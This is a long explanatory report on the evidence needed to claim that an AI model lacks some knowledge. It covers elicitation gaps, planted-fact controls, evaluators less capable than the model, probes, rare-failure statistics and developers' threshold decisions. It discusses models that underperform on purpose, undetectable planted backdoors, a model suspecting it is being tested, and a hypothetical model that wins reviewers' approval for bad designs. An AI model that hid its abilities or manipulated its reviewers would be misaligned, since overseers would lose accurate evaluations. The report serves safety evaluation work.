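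Before filtering, the laboratory could plant 200 documents in the raw data, each stating an invented fact about how people behave. The share that gets through estimates how much the filter misses. The laboratory would then question the trained model about the facts in those documents, and the share it turns out to know shows how often the tests detect what the filter missed. The documents should resemble the ones the laboratory is worried about, such as an instrument manual with a remark about operators, because a filter that catches textbook pages may miss such remarks. They should be written by people who didn't build the filter.

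A good record can reduce the amount of testing. Without one, the laboratory has to consider everything people have written about people. Suppose the record shows that the laboratory trained the model from random weights on only crystal structures, simulation results, instrument manuals and journal papers. Crystal structures and simulation results seem unlikely to teach a model psychology, so the tests can concentrate on the manuals and papers. The laboratory can list the stated and implied information in those documents about operators, authors and referees, and write questions about it. It could also train a second comparison model without the manuals and papers. If that model predicts reviewers' choices as well as the original does, the manuals and papers probably taught the original little that helps it predict them.

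The record narrows the search only if somebody has checked that it is true. Liu's first corpus also had a dynasty for every book.

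## Testing systems more capable than their evaluators

Every test described so far relies on a person or program to recognise the knowledge when it appears. Suppose the materials model became better than any psychologist at predicting which designs reviewers will approve. The laboratory's psychologists might then mark a correct prediction wrong. Whether any finite amount of testing can support a restriction claim about such a system depends on what its testers can still demonstrate, mark or check.

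### What people can demonstrate or mark

Fine-tuning brings out an ability only if the training rewards the model's best answers more than its ordinary ones. The researchers who unlocked the password-locked models could do this because they had good answers to train on. They might not be able to do it for a skill that people lack.

Training on human demonstrations rewards a model for resembling them, so a model that could do better than the demonstrator scores worse when it does. When people instead mark the model's own answers, they have to be able to tell a better answer from a worse one. If markers comparing two predictions pick the better one 52% of the time, it takes about 2,500 comparisons for that two-point edge over chance to reach twice its standard error. At 50%, no number of comparisons gives a useful signal, and below 50%, training makes the model worse.

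A model may also underperform because it learned from human writing and so answers as a person would. If asked which of two reports a referee will reject, it may give the guess an engineer would probably make, even though it has the information to make a better one. Training it on human demonstrations would strengthen this tendency.

If a model is only slightly more capable than its testers, they may be able to make up the difference by taking more time. A tester could spend a week checking something the model produced in five minutes. But a model that is worse than people at most things can still be far better at a particular task. Because it was trained on much of the internet, it might recognise the author of an anonymous review from the writing style. A tester in a hurry could not do this and might not think to test for it.

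Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a system that discovers a kind of software flaw unknown to people. Evaluators could not fine-tune the model to show this skill because no training examples of the flaw would exist. They also suggest that a language model trained on genetic data as well as text might notice biological threats that people miss. Evaluators would not test for threats they had never thought of.

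However, marking doesn't always take expertise. AlphaZero could surpass human players because the rules of chess determine who has won, and Lean can check a proof that no mathematician could have written. The laboratory could fine-tune the materials model to predict the verdicts in old review records, and mark each prediction against the reviewers' decision. Nobody at the laboratory would have to predict as well as the model. The comparison model would need the same training, to show how much of the skill came from the records.

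This works for predicting verdicts, but not for the ability to get a bad design approved, which worries the laboratory most. To reward that ability, the laboratory has to know which approved designs are bad, and the review was supposed to find that out. The laboratory could plant known flaws in some designs, but that would test the model only on flaws its engineers understand.

Positive controls have a similar limit. If nobody can demonstrate or grade a skill, the laboratory usually won't have a model known to have it, so it can't estimate the probability of detecting that skill. A skill that no test could reveal adds to the undetectable share and raises the floor.

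### What an evaluator can tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception*, a single-author preprint from October 2026, puts the evaluator's limits into mathematics. It describes an evaluator *A* and a model *B* by which inputs each can tell apart. If *P*ₐ(*s*) is what *A* perceives when it receives input *s*, then *s* and *s′* are the same to *A* when

*P*ₐ(*s*) = *P*ₐ(*s′*)

The evaluator, *A*, sorts all possible inputs into groups, which together form *A*'s partition. *A* can tell which group an input belongs to, but cannot distinguish between inputs in the same group. The model, *B*, has a partition too. *B* is at least as sharp as *A* if any two inputs that *B* cannot tell apart are also indistinguishable to *A*. Alternatively, each may draw distinctions that the other misses. According to the preprint, this is probably the usual case.

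The theory assumes that an agent's reply depends on the input only through what the agent perceives, so the agent has to give the same reply to two inputs it can't tell apart.

To compare the two partitions, the preprint defines an "echo test". *A* sends an input and accepts any reply that it can't tell apart from that input. Two results follow, provided that every one of *A*'s groups contains a possible reply:

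- If two inputs are the same to *B* but different to *A*, *B* fails on at least one of them. It gives both the same reply, and *A* can't accept one reply for both.
- If *B* is at least as sharp as *A*, some way of replying lets it pass on every input. It can pass whether it draws exactly *A*'s distinctions or many more.

An evaluator *A* can therefore detect when a model *B* misses a distinction that *A* draws, but it can't show that *B* draws no distinctions beyond *A*'s own. The preprint also proves that passing any other test *A* can mark reveals nothing more about *B*'s partition than passing this one does.

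Its worked example has twenty solutions to a problem, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The evaluator reads only the final answer, so it sorts the solutions into ten groups of two. Three of the models it might test are:

| Model | What it reads | Result of the echo test |
|---|---|---|
| Full reader | The reasoning and the answer | Can pass on all twenty |
| Answer reader | Only the answer | Can pass on all twenty |
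| Misreader | Only the answer, and takes every 8 for a 3 | Fails on at least one solution ending in 3 or 8 |

The evaluator catches the misreader but can't distinguish the full reader from the answer reader, because it looks only at the final answer. This would be true even if the full reader hid nothing and copied out every solution exactly, including the flawed reasoning.

Reading the reasoning would help such an evaluator, but giving the two models more time or better prompts would not. The full reader could still pass on all twenty by copying. The answer reader would fail on at least ten, because it can't tell the valid version of a solution from the flawed one and gives both the same reply.

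Language models usually sample their replies, so a model that misses a distinction might pass by luck. Let *p* and *q* be the chances that its reply falls into the right group for each of two inputs that it can't tell apart. It draws both replies from the same probabilities, and no reply is in both groups, so *p* + *q* is at most 1. The chance of passing on both inputs is therefore

*pq* ≤ 1/4

If the evaluator sends each input *m* times, the model's chance of passing every time is at most 1/4*ᵐ*. With five attempts at each input, that is less than one in 1,000. Catching the model is easy once the evaluator has found such a pair, but the preprint doesn't calculate how long finding one would take.

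### How much applies when the model hides nothing

The preprint is largely about models that underperform on purpose, and if a model did so, its failures would support a restriction claim even less. Some of the results apply even to honest models. An evaluator's verdict can't depend on a difference that the evaluator doesn't perceive. If the laboratory's engineers see two designs as equally good, they will give both the same mark, even if the model noticed that reviewers would receive them differently.

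The evaluator can conclude more from a failure when the model is "cooperative", which the preprint defines as passing the echo test whenever the model's partition allows. If a cooperative model fails, the evaluator learns that the model misses at least one distinction. This supports a narrow restriction claim about that distinction but does not limit what else the model can tell apart. Cooperation in this sense requires more than honesty, because the model must also know what the evaluator can tell apart and produce a suitable reply.

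An open model may also reveal distinctions that its evaluators don't make. Suppose the laboratory's engineers collect pairs of reports that they consider equally good and ask the materials model to rank the reports in each pair. If the model keeps putting the same report first, whatever order they are shown in, it is responding to something the engineers had not counted as a difference. The engineers would still have to find out what it was and whether it had anything to do with people.

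The larger difficulty is that a system can tell two things apart without knowing anything about them. The materials model can repeat the words "referee" and "operator" correctly, so it can distinguish them, even if it knows nothing about either. The preprint acknowledges that any system able to copy its prompt already has the finest possible partition, and that such a system's wrong answers come from a lack of competence. Proving that a model can't distinguish two kinds of reader would be a strong argument that it knows nothing about how they differ, but we can't use this argument for a language model that can repeat its prompt.

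The theory also doesn't cover whether the model can compute the replies it needs. "Can pass" means only that some rule maps what the model perceives to acceptable replies. A model that can distinguish all chess positions can play perfectly in this sense, because a rule giving the best move in each position exists. The preprint states this limit and treats the computation as a further capability. Its results therefore show what knowledge an evaluator's marks could fail to reflect, but not how likely a real system is to have that knowledge.

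Choosing the evaluator is a further problem because, according to the preprint, a pass does not show whether the evaluator was capable enough for the task. Confirming that it was would take a more capable evaluator, which would itself need to be checked. In the laboratory, a physical test can sometimes avoid this regress. Two beams may look identical to every engineer, but if one breaks under load, anyone can see the difference. There is no equally obvious sign that a report has been worded to suit its reader.

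### The same limit for probes

The preprint also applies its argument to probes. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model's internal activity must differ between them. But the activity may also differ when the readings are the same, because the probe may give one reading for several internal states.

Every linear probe that takes more than one number as input gives some different inputs the same score. For example, a probe with a weight of 1 on the first of two numbers and 0 on the second gives a score of 2 to both (2, 5) and (2, −3). A probe that reduces 4,000 numbers to a single score misses many more such differences. Choosing better weights changes which differences it misses, but it always misses some.

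A probe's failure to find a distinction proves that the model lacks it only if the probe loses no information from the activations it reads, and even then only for that part of the model. A probe that kept all the information would be of little practical use, because different prompts nearly always produce at least slightly different activations. It would find a distinction almost everywhere without showing whether the model used it.

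### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers met a related limit long before language models. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a control system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. The average time to a failure is then

10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait 114 years on average to see one failure. To put a 95% upper limit on the failure rate at this level, by the rule of 3/*n*, all 10,000 copies would have to run for about 342 years without failing.

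Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem, because the common faults tend to appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. For one program, Butler and Finelli estimated that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Many restriction claims require much less reliability than this, and 299 failures are enough to support a limit of 1%. Far more testing is needed when a single success could do great harm and the system runs very often. Suppose the materials model will produce a million designs, and the laboratory wants at most a 1% chance that any of them exploits its reviewers. The rate per design must then be below about one in 100 million, and the laboratory would need to examine 300 million designs without finding a case. A computer might generate that many, but something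 has to judge each one. Butler and Finelli note that even for control software, checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by another calculation. They imagine an observer who has no prior belief about how reliable a program is and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The observer's probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

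*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion such hours. If the observer stops much earlier, most of the confidence that the system will run that long has to come from something other than the observed hours.

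A method's success with earlier models gives less of that confidence than people might hope. If a method has worked in all *n* previous uses, and the observer again starts with no prior belief, the probability that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A laboratory whose filter had worked for ten earlier models could be only 11/12, or about 92%, confident that it would work for the eleventh. This calculation assumes that the new model is similar to the old ones, which is doubtful if it is much more capable.

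In their retrospective newsletter article *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini write that their basic message still holds but that they never set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, which shifts the main doubt to whether the simulation is accurate and the results are marked correctly. They recommend stating a claim with the confidence that the evidence justifies. If that confidence is too low, society can openly decide to accept a weaker requirement or keep the system out of use.

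Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trainer can plant a behaviour in a model so that no efficient test of the model's inputs and outputs will find it. Their theorem doesn't show that ordinary training ever produces such a behaviour.

### Forecasts with error bars

Some evaluation developers accept that nobody can guarantee what a model will fail to do under every future technique, so they propose forecasting it instead. Testers would measure how a model's score rises with the money, labour and computing used for elicitation, then predict the score with 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much. They would base the error bars on how far off earlier forecasts were.

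Suppose the materials model answers 31% of the laboratory's 1,000 questions about equipment users correctly after $10,000 of elicitation, 34% after $100,000 and 37% after $1 million. If each further tenfold increase in spending adds three points, the score would be 40% after $10 million and 43% after $100 million. In 20 earlier forecasts of this kind, the true score was more than four points above the forecast only once, so reasonable upper bounds are about 44% for $10 million and 47% for $100 million. The laboratory's claim uses a figure of 45%, so it could defend the claim against someone with $10 million to spend on elicitation, but not against someone with $100 million.

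Supporters of this approach consider it sufficient for the upper end of such a forecast to stay below a threshold agreed in advance, as long as other safeguards are in place. They also think it would be useful to find that scores follow no reliable trend, because that would give developers a reason to be more cautious. Only more data will show whether there is a reliable trend.

Critics doubt that such a forecast would be much more than experts' impression that the risk is low enough. A 95% bound also leaves out how bad the remaining 5% could be. A long record of small errors in past forecasts would not have prepared forecasters for GPT-4 Turbo's 66-point gain on buffer overflows when only the software around the model changed.

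A system more capable than its evaluators adds another problem, because the earlier forecasts would come from models whose answers people could grade. Error bars based on those models measure how wrong forecasters were about skills that appeared in the scores, but not how much skill the scores missed.

### Elicitation whose assumptions hold

Another position is that elicitation can set an upper bound on risk if the developer justifies each assumption behind it. The developer lists the plausible reasons a model might do worse in the test than in deployment, such as a habit of imitating people or a reluctance to help with harmful tasks. For each reason, the developer then has to show either that it is unlikely or that it also lowers the model's score on the fine-tuning tasks and disappears with training.

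These questions are partly empirical. The developer can make models underperform in several different ways and check that its training restores their performance each time. If it also has a good theory of why the training works, it needs fewer experiments. The results can then support a conclusion about a real model that differs only slightly from the ones tested, with a safety margin for the ability that training failed to recover. People who hold this view would consider this evidence sufficient until the model or the conditions of its use changed, and would then want new tests.

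The choice of tasks can undermine the argument. Suppose the developer has ten kinds of task and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model underperforms on only one kind, there is a 50% chance that kind is left out of training. In that case, training never corrects the underperformance, and the developer mistakes the low score on the final test for the model's limit.

Barnett and Thiergart allow that behavioural tests can be sufficient when evaluators can outdo any attacker, but only for misuse. For a system that acts on its own, they think no result based on observed behaviour could be sufficient with present methods. *What Lies Beyond Perception* allows a developer to argue from behaviour that a model lacks an ability only if the developer assumes the model cooperates.

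Forecasting and careful elicitation both depend on a score that rises when the model uses the ability being tested. The laboratory can score answers to its questions about equipment users because it knows the correct answers. It can therefore support a limited claim about those questions even if the materials model is better than its staff at working the answers out. The laboratory can score the model's ability to get bad designs past reviewers only when its engineers can identify the flaw, so a forecast made from those cases would apply to flaws they understand. For other flaws, the laboratory would have to rely mainly on the training data. Even if that data contained no prohibited documents, the laboratory would not know what a very capable model could infer about its reviewers from the permitted ones.

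## Choosing a standard of evidence and applying it

The laboratory now has test results, probe results and a record of its training data. Before seeing the results, the regulator should decide how much of this evidence is enough. Otherwise, it may set the standard to fit whatever evidence the laboratory has.

### From best effort to proof

The least demanding standard is best-effort elicitation with a safety margin. The developer tries hard to bring out the knowledge, adds a margin to the model's best score, and checks that the total is below the level it considers dangerous. This supports a claim about what people with similar skill and money could get from the model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that Anthropic's first safety policy and Google DeepMind's both discussed a "safety buffer" of this kind, and that OpenAI's relied on one implicitly.

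Those buffers are gaps between a milder "precursor" ability, which testers look for, and a dangerous ability they expect to appear later. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap may be smaller than expected, or that both abilities may appear at once. A margin on a test score has a similar weakness, because it must be larger than an elicitation gap that nobody has measured. Adding 20 points to GPT-4 Turbo's 5% on buffer overflows, for example, would have given 25%, far below the 71% the model reached with better software.

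This standard is popular partly because it requires few resources. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The institute lists no such trial for the six other developers it covers. Even if nobody in a group of ten had produced a workable plan, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate would have been about 26%.

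Outside tests can be small too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had ten business days and used five tasks to test how much Claude Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research (METR, 2026). It wrote that it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold, so a developer could not cite its work as certification.

A stronger standard is elicitation with measured detection, in which testers also search for planted knowledge and report how much they miss. If they find nothing else, a reader can estimate how likely they were to miss knowledge that was there, at least if it resembles what they planted. This takes more work, since testers must find 59 out of 59 planted facts to show that they miss fewer than 5%. Greenblatt and colleagues did an early version of this with their password-locked models, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi defend the part of the standard about the number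 of trials.

The regulator could also require agreement between tests, internal evidence and provenance. A mislabeled data source and a badly chosen prompt are unrelated mistakes, and both would have to occur to hide the same knowledge. This standard can support a probabilistic claim about the weights. To meet it, the developer needs a complete record of the data and a comparison model, which costs about as much to train as the original if it is the same size. Littlewood and Strigini's argument leads to this standard, because when the observation period is short, most of the confidence has to come from other evidence.

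Anthropic uses several kinds of evidence to judge how its models behave. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company intends to keep arguments that don't depend on realistic behavioural tests, such as those based on monitoring models in use. One reason is that tests may not predict how the newest model behaves elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model.

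Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines four arguments of this kind to conclude that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", although it takes each argument alone to show only that this is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion is reasonable if the arguments would fail for different reasons, but if one mistaken assumption could undermine all four, together they support little more than the best of them does alone.

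The strongest standard is a mathematical proof about the weights, which would cover every permitted input. Researchers have achieved something like this only for very small networks.

### What "cannot rule out" changes

A developer could add safeguards only when tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. It would then benefit from poor elicitation, because it would add no safeguards when a test failed to elicit the ability. Alternatively, it could add safeguards unless it has shown that the model lacks the ability. Failed tests would then help it make that case only to the extent that they are good evidence of absence, so it would have a reason to improve its elicitation.

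Anthropic adopted the stricter rule. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that a model needs stronger protections if it reaches a capability threshold in the company's policy, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers ten kinds of test, including virology tasks, expert questioning and trials with human participants.

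Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that after those tests the company "could not rule out" the need for stronger protections and was applying them as a precaution. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed the previous model, and some outside testers had found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic added that it might return to lighter protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

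The two rules can lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence. After five failed searches, and with an undetectable share of 0.2, the materials model had an 8.2% chance of having the knowledge. That figure is irrelevant under a rule that requires a demonstration, but it is too high under a rule that requires a probability below 1%.

The regulator can derive such a limit from what is at stake. Suppose safeguards cost *C* and would prevent a harm of size *H* that happens only if the model has the knowledge. If *P* is the probability that it does, the safeguards are worth their cost when

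*P* × *H* > *C*, or *P* > *C*/*H*

If the harm would be 100 times as costly as the safeguards, the limit is 1%. This assumes that the safeguards always work and that the harm is certain without them. If either assumption is false, the limit is higher.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly successful elicitation can end uncertainty about a model's capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" capability in Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

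Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the threshold. In tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser. Failed attempts over those weeks, however many, could not have shown as firmly that the model did not meet the threshold.

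### When a developer does rule something out

A developer that uses this rule still has to draw a line somewhere, because there is always a higher threshold. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed its third level of protection, but that it had ruled out the need for the fourth. Obsolete's *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objected that the company's policy did not publicly define the fourth level at the time. A spokesperson replied that the promise to define it came from an outdated version of the policy. Even if the promise no longer applied, outsiders cannot check whether a model falls short of a standard they have not seen.

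In September 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, a threshold concerning new chemical and biological weapons. The model's *System Card* (2026) says Anthropic treats it as able to help with known weapons (CB-1) but not with new ones. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, and several weaknesses that had kept Mythos below the CB-2 threshold had not improved.

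A visible weakness is better evidence than a blank answer because it shows testers something about how the model fails, for example by repeatedly misjudging which technical details matter in a task. But better prompts or software might correct the weakness, so a judgement based on it still relies on failed elicitation. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that most of the earlier judgement about Mythos rested on models failing in tests to give good strategic judgement, expert ideas and well-calibrated advice.

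The tests of Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, show how hard such failures are to interpret. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had significant problems with the product and its tools, not necessarily with the model, so the low scores may partly reflect an elicitation gap. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but he wants Anthropic to state what score would have crossed the threshold.

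The threshold had also changed earlier in the year. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that it used to cover models that could "significantly help" people make new weapons, and now covers only those that could stand in for scarce human experts. Anthropic called this a clarification in its system card, but Mowshowitz considers it a weakening. A model could meet the old wording but not the new one, so readers need to know the date of the definition to interpret "not CB-2".

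Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. If Anthropic's judgement about CB-2 is wrong, the safeguards may still prevent some of the harm.

### Where inability arguments depend on elicitation

Developers can set out such a judgement as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Goemans and colleagues, is one example. An inability argument about the materials model winning approval for bad designs would need at least four premises:

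1. The laboratory has identified the ways in which the model could exploit its reviewers.
2. Anyone or anything able to exploit them could also do the test tasks.
3. The testers got close to the model's best performance on those tasks.
4. That performance was below the agreed limit.

The fourth premise is a measurement, but the third is a claim about elicitation that none of the other premises supports. If the testers used poor prompts, the model could fail every task and the argument would still look complete. Barnett and Thiergart find that many safety cases make the same assumption, that a model probably can't do harm with an ability it did not show.

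The second premise can partly make up for weak elicitation if the test tasks are much easier than the real one. Someone who can't boil an egg after a week of coaching probably can't run a restaurant kitchen. But this inference holds only if the harder task depends on the easier one. For example, the materials model might fail to predict which of two reports a referee will prefer, but still write reports that referees like because it has learned a habit from published papers.

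Writing the argument out this way makes the weak premise easy to find. The regulator can ask for positive controls to support the third premise and reject the whole case if there are none.

### Limits that need no elicitation

It would be better to have a limit that does not depend on how well anyone tested the model. One candidate is storage capacity, since a model can't store more information than its weights can hold.

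Morris and colleagues estimated this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can reproduce them only by memorising. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. If the same figure holds for a model with 7 billion weights, its capacity is

7 × 10⁹ × 3.6 / 8 ≈ 3.15 × 10⁹ bytes

or about 3 gigabytes. A textbook compresses to a few megabytes, so there is room for about a thousand of them. For a 3-megabyte textbook not to fit, the model would have to have fewer than about 6.7 million weights. And the fact that referees like short reports takes up only a few bytes.

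The laboratory might reply that crystal structures have already filled the space. To show that no room remains for one textbook, it would have to know both the capacity and the amount in use to within about 0.1%. A 1% error in the capacity would be about 31 megabytes, or ten textbooks.

There is one limit that does rule out knowledge. Processing data cannot add information about the outside world, so if the data and starting weights contain no information about something, neither do the trained weights. In symbols, if *X* is the thing in question, *D* everything that went into training and *W* the final weights, then

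*I*(*X*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A laboratory that picks a random password after training ends can be certain that the weights don't contain it. It needs no tests at all, provided the password is long enough that nobody could guess it. Psychology is different because people wrote the manuals and papers, so *I*(*X*; *D*) is above zero and the limit allows the model to know something.

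### How far proofs about weights have got

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers. They then proved from the networks' weights that their accuracy was at least a certain level.

The simplest way to prove this is to run the network on every possible input. If the input is four numbers from 0 to 63, a computer can easily check all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possibilities. The researchers also wrote shorter proofs that relied on an account of how the network worked. More faithful accounts gave guarantees closer to the network's true accuracy. But small errors that followed no pattern added up from one step to the next, which the researchers identified as a central obstacle.

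The method is far from usable on the materials model. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts alone, too many to check, so the proof would have to rely on an account of how the network works. Nobody has such an account for a model with billions of weights, and unexplained errors could build up over many more layers.

A proof also needs an exact statement to prove, and "human psychology" has no mathematical definition, unlike "the largest of four numbers". The statement could not cover all prompts either, because a prompt that contained a psychology textbook would let the model answer questions about psychology. Someone would have to define mathematically which prompts supply the knowledge and which only elicit it. A regulator that demanded proof today would in effect reject every restriction claim about a language model.

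### The verdict on the materials model

The strictest standard the laboratory can realistically try to meet is agreement between tests, the model's internals and the provenance of its training data. The three would agree if all the laboratory's searches found nothing, the probes did no better on the materials model than on the comparison model, and an audit found no prohibited documents.

The audit lowers the prior from 0.3 to 0.05. With an undetectable share of 0.2, the floor falls to

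0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1.04%

compared with 7.9% before. After the five searches that the laboratory actually ran, the figure is 1.08%. This is slightly above the regulator's limit of 1%, and more searches of the same kind cannot bring it below.

The result depends on two assumptions about the audit. To lower the prior that far, a clean result has to be about eight times as likely when the knowledge is absent as when it is present. If data without the knowledge always passes, the audit must miss no more than 12% of the cases in which the data would have taught the model about people. The calculation also assumes that the undetectable share is still 0.2 among the cases the audit missed. But an audit is most likely to miss knowledge the model inferred from permitted documents, and that knowledge is also hard to test for. If the undetectable share among the missed cases is 0.6, the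 floor is 3.1%.

The laboratory should therefore withdraw the sentence "the model has no knowledge of human psychology". It can replace it with narrower claims that match the strengths set out earlier, along with the claim about how the model behaves in deployment:

| Claim about | May the laboratory make it? | Wording | What would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Yes | "The model answered none of 300 psychology questions drawn at random from those customers might ask. With 95% confidence, it answers at most 1% of such questions." | A higher rate in use, or any change to the weights or tools |
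| Named evaluators | Yes, as a record of what they tried | "Five specialists with the weights, six months and $500,000 of computing got no more than 10 of 500 questions above a 5% success rate. They found 18 of 20 planted facts." | An eleventh question above that rate, or a new method that finds what the specialists missed |
| Reviewers in deployment | Yes, for the inputs tested | "On 400 pairs of explanations, the model matched readers' preferences no more often than a comparison model did, to within about 7 points." | A clear difference on new inputs, or a customer who adds correspondence with reviewers |
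| Anything in the weights | Only as a probability | "We estimate a 1% chance that the weights hold such knowledge, assuming 5% before testing and an undetectable share of 20%." | A relevant document in the training data, a planted form that the tests miss, or any clear lead over the comparison model |

The claim about evaluators is limited to what the specialists did, because "cannot" would also cover methods they did not try. The claim about reviewers would be false if the materials model had matched readers in 68% of pairs and the comparison model in 52%, as in the earlier example. All four claims apply to the model without documents about its users, because the safety manual alone raised its score on questions about those users to 68%.

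The laboratory should not yet assert the other half of its original claim, that the model knows nothing about being a trained AI. The audit looked for material about people, so it provides little evidence on this point. Even training data with no material about AI might not be enough to justify the claim, because the format of the training tasks could indicate that the model is being trained.

On this evidence, the regulator should not let the laboratory treat its reviewers as a fully independent check. It can still let the laboratory use the model, as long as the reviewers are not the only safeguard. For example, the laboratory could test physical samples of each design and ask some reviewers to judge the design from measurements, without reading the model's report. These precautions would protect against a model that knows what reviewers like, whether or not this one does.

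### If nobody can meet the worst-case standard

One objection to a worst-case standard is that no developer can ever meet it, because someone could always suggest another prompt or another hidden form of knowledge. Every model would then receive the verdict "cannot rule out", which would not help anyone tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

This is a good objection to a rule that demands certainty. Such a rule would amount to a ban, and developers would have no reason to improve their evidence if it couldn't change the outcome. Safeguards also have drawbacks. Help Net Security reports that those on Anthropic's widely available Fable model block most biology research tasks, many of which must be legitimate. A regulator that applied them to every model would prevent some harm but also block a lot of useful research.

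But a regulator can consider the worst case without demanding certainty. It can ask how likely it is that the tests missed something, set a limit based on the harm, and decide in advance what happens if the developer can't meet it. Under such rules, developers do reach different decisions about different models. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 far enough below its weapons threshold to release with ordinary protections, but a few months later judged that it could not say the same of Opus 4. The materials model's figure is 7.9% without an audit and about 1% with one, so the laboratory benefited from checking its data.

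A model that misses the limit can still be used. People kept putting computers in aircraft after Butler and Finelli's calculation, but nobody could justify relying on a computer alone by testing it for a few years. Similarly, the laboratory can use the materials model as long as it keeps the physical tests. If it wants to remove them, it has to reduce the undetectable share by finding a way to detect the kinds of knowledge that its present elicitation tests would miss.
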